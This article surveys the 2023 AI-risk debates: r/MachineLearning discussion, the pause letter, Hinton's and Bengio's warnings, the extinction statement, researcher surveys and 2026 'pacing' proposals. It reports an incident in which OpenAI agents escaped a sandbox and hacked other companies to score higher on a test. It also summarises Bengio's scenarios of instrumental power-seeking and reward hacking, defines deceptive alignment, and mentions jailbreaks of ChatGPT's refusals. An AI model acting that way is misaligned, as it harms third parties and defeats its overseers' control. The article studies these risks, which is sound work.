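# r/MachineLearning and the AI Risk Debates of 2023

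## The forum and what its members argued before the pause letter

r/MachineLearning is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where machine learning researchers, engineers and students discuss papers and news of the field. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program picks up its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. In 2023, after the chatbot ChatGPT had made the technology famous, people in the field argued in public over whether advanced AI could endanger humanity as a whole. The best-known of them signed open letters and gave interviews, so their positions are easy to document. The members of the forum argued too, but outsiders recorded very little of it.

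The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, an entry in a directory of online communities, gives the forum roughly 3.1 million members in late 2026. The yearly gains it lists add up to about 2.8 million by the end of 2023. Anyone can join without showing credentials, so these figures count interested people, not experts. The entry describes the forum as one for data scientists and machine learning engineers. It also reproduces a short notice that sends beginners and career questions to other forums, and discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, to r/singularity, a forum about runaway technological change. If a similar notice was up in 2023, a thread about superhuman AI was already slightly out of place on r/MachineLearning.

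Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who all matter to the later argument, had taken questions from Reddit's users years before. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. LeCun's session took place on 15 May 2014, according to Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014). KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates Hinton's to that November, and a blog post, *hintons ama is must read* (2015), places it on "the Machine Learning Reddit". Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016) has extracts from both sessions and from an undated one with Bengio.

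The discussion was mostly technical. Hinton said it was "a disaster" that max-pooling, a standard shortcut in image-recognition networks, worked so well, because it throws away information about where things are. In *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection published by the blog FastML, LeCun warned readers against anyone who claimed to have a solution to AGI. He suggested asking such people what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard image-recognition tests. This was sensible advice in 2014, and it may help explain why people trained in the same habits later responded badly to arguments about extinction, since nobody can report an error rate for a catastrophe that has not happened. None of the fifteen highlights that Analytics Vidhya picked from five such sessions concerns danger from AI, but the same article recommends a popular Reddit discussion under the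 heading "Artificial Intelligence will take over the World", so people on Reddit were already discussing the subject.

People in machine learning also used Reddit to argue about their own field. In 2020, a post listing eight "toxicity problems" in the field, including broken peer review, drew about 3,300 upvotes and nearly 600 comments in a week, according to Synced's *Viral Post Highlights ‘Toxicity Problems’ in the Machine Learning Community* (2020).

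### ChatGPT, alignment and existential risk

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on enormous amounts of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *ChatGPT in society* reports that the most successful models of the time had hundreds of billions of them. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a chat interface to one of these models, GPT-3.5, which had been trained further on people's judgements of its answers. It could hold a conversation and admit mistakes, but it also produced fluent nonsense. *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit* reports that it had more than 100 million users by January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which accepted images as well as text and answered more accurately.

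Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some writers use "value alignment" more broadly, for the problem of making sure that AI turns out well by human standards. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates this from the narrower "control problem" of how people could stay in charge of a system much more intelligent than they are. It gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. He specified his wish badly, leaving out most of what he cared about, and found out only when it came true.

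Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People often confuse it with alignment. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a stereotype of the "Alignment" camp as people who care mainly about extinction, see it as a technical problem and believe the excitement about AI is justified. But a chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted accuracy is also an alignment failure, though it threatens nobody's survival. Someone can spend a career working on alignment and still think existential risk is far-fetched.

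### The thread of February 2023

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4's, someone asked on r/MachineLearning whether readers worried about AI safety and alignment the way Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, had argued for years that a superhuman AI would, by default, kill everyone. One participant replied in a comment, then adapted it into a post for LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded and where worry about AI is common. He titled it *Normie response to Normie AI Safety Skepticism*, applying "normie", slang for an ordinary outsider, to both himself and the people he was answering.

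This summary comes from one participant, a man who disagreed with the majority he was summarising. He thought most commenters had not given AI safety much thought, and admitted that he was not especially well read on it. He gives no counts and names no commenter. He clearly attributes only the first of the three objections he lists to people in the thread. He introduces the other two as scepticism he "tends to see", which could include conversations elsewhere. The post is therefore decent evidence that certain objections were in circulation, but not of how common each one was.

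He says many commenters object that the danger is too far off to worry about now. He grants that this is fair, given how uncertain forecasts are, but replies that people may have exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a repeatedly doubling quantity grows. He adds that there is more time to make AGI safe if it is distant, but that if it is close, the consequences are grave enough that it is "better safe than sorry", as with nuclear safety and epidemiology.

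That reply works against anyone who is confident that AGI is far away, but less well against someone who merely thinks there are better things to do first. Whether to start now depends on how long until AGI arrives and how long alignment will take. If AGI is thirty years off and alignment needs twenty years of work, a ten-year wait still leaves enough time. If AGI is twenty years off and alignment needs thirty, the work is already late. The objection is weak because it includes an estimate of only the first quantity, but the reply includes no estimate of the second either. The comparisons are also weak, because nuclear engineers and epidemiologists had reactors and outbreaks to study, while in early 2023 nobody had a superintelligent system to study. A sceptic could reasonably ask what the precaution would consist of and whether it would still apply to whatever people eventually built. Exponential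 growth bias is a mistake only if the thing that matters is growing exponentially, which was part of what the two sides disagreed about.

The next objection is that aligning AI is pointless because corporations and governments will abuse it anyway, as they already abuse narrower systems. A footnote to *Normie response to Normie AI Safety Skepticism* explains "abused" as exploitative use that fails to benefit communities, or harms them, and gives social media as the example. He answers that people in AI safety also think about this, that alignment and governance go together, and that there are enough people in the world to work on both.

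This is the best of his replies. The objection shows that alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome, but not that it is useless, because a system that nobody can steer is dangerous whoever owns it. The objection also depends on the narrow meaning of "alignment". In the wider sense, a system is aligned only if it turns out well for people generally, so one that serves an abusive government was never aligned.

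But a stronger version of the objection remains. If alignment means that an AI does what its owner wants, then progress on alignment makes AI more useful to bad owners, and could leave the world worse off until governance catches up. The fact that other people are working on governance does not answer this objection. In his own example, social media, the abuse continues even though plenty of people were already working on the harms.

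Finally, he responds to people who do not expect AGI to be unsafe and to people who have heard the arguments and remain unconvinced. He tells the first group that alignment might come by default, without much effort, and that he would love it to, but he again falls back on "better safe than sorry". He tells the second group that he understands, but that he has not seen actual arguments for their position. Their views seem to him to come mostly from gut feeling, in contrast to the papers, books and websites that make the case for concern.

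He mostly fails to answer here. "Better safe than sorry" is not a convincing argument unless someone says how likely the harm is and what would be lost by taking the precaution. Otherwise, it would justify guarding against anything. Someone who finds an argument unconvincing can point to the premise that lacks support without having to offer a rival theory. He links to the arguments for concern but does not explain any of them, so readers of the post cannot tell which premise the sceptics were supposed to be rejecting.

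His remark about missing arguments was wrong about the literature, though it may have fairly described what he had read. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) appeared the following month with a long bibliography, which included pieces from years earlier, such as *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, and replies from people who thought the sceptics mistaken. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* collects some specific objections, including that the worried camp never describes how AI would cause extinction, that it attaches probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and that its comparison with nuclear weapons is faulty. One reader of the LessWrong post offered him a series of essays arguing that deceptive alignment is unlikely. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that doing so will let it pursue other aims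 later. The reader added that the essays did not address other dangers.

All this is harder to interpret because the original question was whether people worried as Yudkowsky does, and his view is close to the most pessimistic there is. The participant notes that many people disagree with Yudkowsky and are still concerned about AI safety. Someone who answered "no" might have thought the risk was nonsense, or put it at five per cent and disliked the tone.

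### What the Reddit data covers

There is more evidence for Reddit as a whole. For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023. They searched Reddit for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "LLM" and "AI", then removed duplicates and bot output. A clustering program sorted the comments into 232 topics. They used GPT-3.5 to label each comment positive, neutral or negative, and checked its labels against 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand. The model scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good enough for broad comparisons but unreliable for fine ones.

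The largest topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments. Games came next, then prompts and models, then OpenAI and the industry. Jobs came tenth. Extinction and alignment were not in the top ten, but those ten topics covered only 29 per cent of the comments, and talk of danger could easily fall under broader topics such as AI's impact on society. Comments about consciousness, the AI industry, art and jobs were more often negative than positive, while comments about using GPT models leaned positive.

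Qi and colleagues also found that "tech-centric" forums used more positive and more negative emotional language than the rest, which they describe as greater polarisation. This is not a finding about machine learning practitioners. The tech-centric group consists of seven forums, used mostly by enthusiasts and users of the technology. It does not include r/MachineLearning, and r/singularity alone supplies 44 per cent of its comments. Remarks by Hanjia Lyu, one of the researchers, could suggest a broader finding, because he later told the University of Rochester what "the tech community" liked (productivity, open-source models) and what worried it (ethics, social impact, regulation, chatbots' errors). Nor do higher averages for both kinds of emotion show two hostile camps, since the same excitable commenters could be producing both.

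It is unclear whether r/MachineLearning was in the sample at all. It is not among the ten forums with the most comments, and the paper does not list the other 378. The tenth forum, r/slatestarcodex, contributed 665 comments, so r/MachineLearning contributed at most that many, under 2 per cent of the total. It is odd that a forum of nearly three million people ranked lower for comments about AI than a forum for readers of a single blog, and this is probably because of how the search worked. The keywords did not include "machine learning" or "alignment", for instance.

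*Tweeting AI* (2017) sampled r/MachineLearning and two neighbouring forums between November 2016 and March 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. Its data included each user's hundred most recent posts, collected to learn who the users were. A study of 2023 would need the same kind of check.

None of these records can show how opinion on r/MachineLearning divided between the worried and the unworried, how many commenters were researchers rather than students or passers-by, or how the forum's mood changed during 2023. Surveys of AI researchers are a much better guide to what the profession thought. Qi and colleagues noticed a surge of talk about AI across the internet in April and connected it with GPT-4. But the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, had come out in late March, and their pooled totals cannot separate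 its effect from GPT-4's.

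## The letter calling for a six-month pause

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and drew wide attention about six days later. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduces the text. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Labs could keep selling their existing models and training weaker ones, and the institute stressed that it did not want to halt AI development in general. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

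The institute did not explain how anyone would apply the limit "more powerful than GPT-4", which could refer to test scores or to the amount of computation used in training. A lab cannot be sure of a model's scores until it has trained the model, and OpenAI had not published the computation figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only have guessed at it. The institute also did not name an inspector. It asked for "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power, which would probably be the way to detect a big training run, but it listed this among the things to build during the pause, so the labs would have had to stop before anyone could check whether they had.

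The institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted new regulators, ways of marking AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Cecil Burrow, a commenter at Daily Nous, guessed that all this would take six years rather than six months.

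The institute justified the urgency by citing an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all the jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two are about existential risk. The institute also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had arrived.

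### Who signed, and why

Over 1,100 people had signed by the night of 28 March 2023, according to Daily Nous. They included Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Some other names were false. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that supposed signatories denied any involvement, and Yann LeCun's name was listed for a while although he had not signed. The institute had been posting names before checking them, so the earliest totals are a little unreliable. It later tightened the process.

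In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) put the number of signatures at over 50,000 less than two months after the letter was published. They wrote the paper, for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), because they suspected that people were treating each signature as an endorsement of the whole letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, mostly the first hundred with public email addresses, plus nearly everyone on the early list with a connection to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

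Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. But they shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast.

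Most of these signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that it would take regulators, not a thousand signatures, to make a difference. James Koppel, whose main worry was existential risk, was willing to do a lot to convince a single person to take AI risks more seriously. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and people's attachment to chatbots. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), compared the companies unfavourably with civil engineers, who do not test a new kind of bridge by letting the public walk on it.

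The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Struckman and Kupiec did their survey several weeks after the letter came out, when it was fairly clear that no lab was going to stop, so respondents could easily say they had never expected a pause. Their disagreement with the letter's text is harder to explain as hindsight. The 50,000 signatures are decent evidence of alarm about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence of how many people expected AI to end humanity.

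### Objections to pausing

Many readers asked how anyone could enforce a pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop. Supporters could reply that very few organisations could train a model on GPT-4's scale in 2023, so there were few to watch. That answer is reasonable for a handful of American companies but much weaker for foreign governments, and it gets weaker each year as more organisations become able to train such models.

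The letter also set no test for starting or ending the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when evaluations reveal dangerous abilities, points out that the calls for a moratorium were not tied to such evaluations. It cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is easy to agree with while "sufficiently" is undefined, but a conditional pause does at least give a lab a reason to stop and some idea of when it can start again.

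Others worried that a pause would help less conscientious developers. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, commenting at Daily Nous, suggested that conscientious developers would heed the letter and fall behind those who ignored it. The institute answered that every key developer should stop. But the limit was set at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and OpenAI was well ahead. Its competitors could have kept training until they matched GPT-4, so at first only OpenAI would have had to stop. After six months, several companies might have had equally capable models and a reason to rush.

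Whether that would have been worse depends on whether OpenAI would have kept its lead and used it to be careful. OpenAI lost its lead even without a pause. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as winning the race.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism had prompted the r/MachineLearning thread in February, did not sign because he thought the institute was asking for too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt in an essay for *Time* magazine. The institute had asked for a pause of "at least" six months and written that labs should develop powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, so one can read the letter as supporting a much longer pause. But the institute did not specify who would decide that the labs could resume. A lab that waited six months and published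 some safety protocols could have claimed to have complied.

Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. The philosopher Mark Alfano, also at Daily Nous, complained of "an embarrassing amount of AI-hype". He argued that AI would not automate all the jobs, because it depended on a supply of human writing that was nearly used up, and that the people taking control away from everyone else were the very rich, including some of the signatories. He had a point about GPT-4, which could not do most people's jobs. His argument about writing looks much weaker now, though. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that by August 2026 Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own AI tool.

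### Did it distract from present harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the emphasis on extinction. In a 2023 article for *Scientific American*, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna asked people to focus on the real harm AI causes rather than "end-of-humanity hype". Critics who take this view point to harms such as biased automated decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. They argue that speculation about future systems draws attention away from these harms, and that this suits technology companies.

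Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact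 would be.

People who read about extinction mostly did not become less concerned about present harms than the control group, contrary to what one would expect if Bender is right about the public. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Participants in the third study thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

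One result did suggest that existential headlines distract from present harms. In the May study, they lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger June study did not reproduce this result. Its estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero.

These are good experiments, and they are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about biased software. The paper's title is somewhat too confident, because failing to find a consistent effect does not show that there is none. Many people in the control group had also presumably come across the extinction argument already in 2023, so five more headlines may not have made much difference to anyone.

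The bigger problem is that the main measures were separate ratings, so a participant could give high marks to everything. A funder with a fixed budget, a researcher choosing what to work on for the next five years, or a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. If the letter distracted anyone in a way that mattered, it was probably people like these, and testing headlines on the public doesn't measure the effect on them. That would require comparing grants, research topics or hearings before and after March 2023, and separating the letter's influence from everything else that happened that spring. The letter could also have increased attention to present harms. Several of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees cared mainly about those harms and signed because they thought the publicity would help.

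### From pausing to pacing

No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. In a 2025 letter, the Future of Life Institute called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement of May 2023, reported in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that the new letter had over 50,000 signatories. The new request had no fixed term, which addressed the complaint that six months was too short but made a halt even harder to obtain.

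On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A leading lab thus eventually stopped training for a time, but because of its own accident rather than as part of an agreement.

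A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

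The signatories expected AI to take over much of AI research, and feared that its abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. As The Decoder points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI backed the effort as a company, while placing the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

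Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and argued that the slowdown should begin immediately. His company would start by giving outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

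| | Pause letter, March 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Amodei's plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A non-profit, with signatures open to anyone | Employees of leading AI companies | The head of one of those companies |
| Who should act | All AI labs, or governments if the labs fail to | The US government, working with other countries | Anthropic first, then other companies and governments |
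| What they should do | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Develop the means to slow automated AI development | Slow the growth of AI's abilities while training continues |
| How to check | "Verifiable", with no method | No method yet; developing the tools is the request | Outside evaluators inside each company |

The employees' request is much weaker than the 2023 one, since a company could support it in full without delaying any model. But it comes from people who would have to carry out the slowdown, and it more sensibly puts the tools before the slowdown. Amodei's evaluators are a real answer to the question of checking, which the institute left open. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates his own first step, because Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily, while a bank normally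 cannot remove its supervisors. He does want governments to impose the same requirement on other companies.

Amodei also says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is persuasive for laboratory research but less so for the rest of the institute's list, since nobody needs a more capable model to set up a regulator, train auditors or work out how to track large training runs. In July 2026 Amodei signed a statement that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The three years in between would have been useful for building those tools, with or without a pause.

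Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state lawmakers appealed directly to the labs, as the institute had done, and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. At the end of that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it was voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

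In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he proposed legislation that would include them. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replied on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless.

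## Hinton's departure, Bengio's warnings and the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023, about five weeks after the pause letter became news, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving his part-time job at Google. The *New York Times* article that broke the story left some readers thinking he had resigned to criticise the company. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without it reflecting on Google, which he said "has acted very responsibly". According to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" and that people should worry seriously about how to stop AI from getting control over them.

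Hinton had not signed the pause letter, because he did not think the United States should stop while countries such as China carried on. He offered no other plan, saying, "I don't have a solution at present." He had previously thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart people, but his tentative guess was now 5 to 20.

Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. One commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, thought he had been mostly right about the technology but completely wrong about the consequences, since hospitals still needed radiologists, as they do now that ten years have passed.

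### A thousand copies

Hinton had long believed that neural networks were inferior to brains. He changed his mind largely because copies of one digital model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot do.

Suppose an engineer makes a thousand identical copies of a model and gives each copy a different set of a thousand documents. For each copy, the training program works out how to adjust the parameters so that the model predicts its documents better. The program then averages the thousand sets of adjustments and applies the result to every copy. The copies are identical again, and each one benefits from a million documents, although it processed only a thousand. In practice, the program repeats this process in small batches.

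This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. People's brains are wired differently, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's. A person who has learned something has to put it into words, and the listener has to learn it again, slowly.

Engineers were already training large models this way in 2023, so the argument does not depend on any future invention. But a thousand times as many documents do not contain a thousand times as much knowledge, because documents repeat each other, and a child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot needs. The argument also addresses only how much a machine can learn, not whether a machine that knew more than people would try to control them.

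### Bengio's argument, step by step

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, took up that question the same month. His essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, on which Hinton gave comments, set out his reasoning as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, so a system can fit the definition without ever hurting anyone.

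He began with the hypothesis that brains are biological machines and that human-level intelligence must therefore be possible in a machine. Anyone who rejects this has to believe either that intelligence depends on being made of living tissue or that it has some supernatural ingredient, which few scientists believe. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that such a machine will come soon, since working out how to build something possible can take centuries.

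Next, he argued that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people. He gave the argument about copies and added that computers can take in the whole internet, while a human brain has a large capacity but takes in and sends out information slowly. He conceded that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks.

Engineers also knew how to train systems to pursue goals by rewarding them for success. Bengio concluded from these points that somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursued goals on its own. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. So people would be able to build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew how to build a superintelligent one.

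Bengio expected readers to object that "could" does not mean "will", and described how it might happen. In his simplest scenario, someone causes it deliberately. A few people would like to kill a great many others and are held back mostly by a lack of means. If the recipe and the hardware became widely available, one such person could give an AI the goal of destroying humanity. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse bad requests and that users had found ways around this within months.

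It could also happen by accident, through a badly specified goal. An AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that killed much of the population, because people cause the problem and nobody had clearly defined harm. An AI may also adopt subgoals that help with almost any task, such as getting more computing power or removing anyone who might interfere. And it may learn to cheat by pursuing the reward itself instead of what its designers meant to reward. Bengio compared this to how society lets companies seek profit because profit usually comes from useful products, but a company may then find it easier to lobby for favourable laws.

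The weakest premise is that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Bengio got this almost directly from his definitions, reasoning that an AI smarter than everybody could do terrible things. But if it released a computer virus, people would probably have other AI systems, perhaps nearly as capable, looking for the virus and repairing the software it attacked. A single rogue AI is enough for a catastrophe only if attacking is much easier than defending, which may be true of engineered diseases but is less obviously true of hacking. Bengio wrote very little about this in the essay, but a month later *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) raised the possibility of using safe AI systems for protection.

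He suggested that policy start with a ban on autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4. Companies later sold such systems as "agents".

### One sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. The statement is one sentence, in which the signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

The organisers deliberately kept the extinction statement short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. A longer text would have given people more reasons not to sign, as the pause letter had. Even some who signed that letter disagreed with most of it. The organisers also checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to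 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so they avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

Hinton and Bengio headed the extinction statement's list of signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Other signatories included professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, nor did Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist.

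The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in two could sign it, and so could someone who put it at one in a thousand, since even that risk is worth a lot of effort to reduce. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about how much attention the risk deserves, not how likely it is. An executive could sign the statement and keep training larger models without contradicting it. The list of signatories is good evidence that serious people took the danger seriously, but almost no evidence of what they expected to happen or wanted done.

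### "I don't understand how"

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had taught the subject to a very large online audience, replied a week later in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that it could produce biased or false outputs, take jobs and concentrate power, but thought it was saving lives and would do far more good than harm. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies regularly cause panics, including a fear that elevators would give people brain fever. He promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who might be able to explain the danger to him.

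Bengio had already given part of the answer by describing some mechanisms. In his FAQ he said he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry, but that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years. He also said that digital systems had advantages over brains. People who share his concern often add that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves that will beat them.

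The chess comparison answers the demand for a detailed story, but it assumes that a superhuman AI would be working against people, which is what Ng needed someone to explain. It also makes the claim difficult to refute, because failing to find a plausible route to extinction would never count against it. On the other hand, people's mistaken fears about elevators are weak evidence about AI. Each of those fears was wrong for its own reasons, and a list of false alarms leaves out the alarms that were justified.

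Ng also cited Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who said that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the views of the loud people worried about extinction, a claim that a survey can test.

### How far the signatories spoke for the field

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best survey from 2023, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the previous year. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. Most were offered $50.

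Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| How likely is it that... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| people's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

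Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates.

Manning was partly right. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Most considered alignment an important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Yet most respondents also put the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent or more, and 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

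AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that 1,580 researchers took part, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both figures are close to those of 2023, so opinion probably changed little in the year after the extinction statement.

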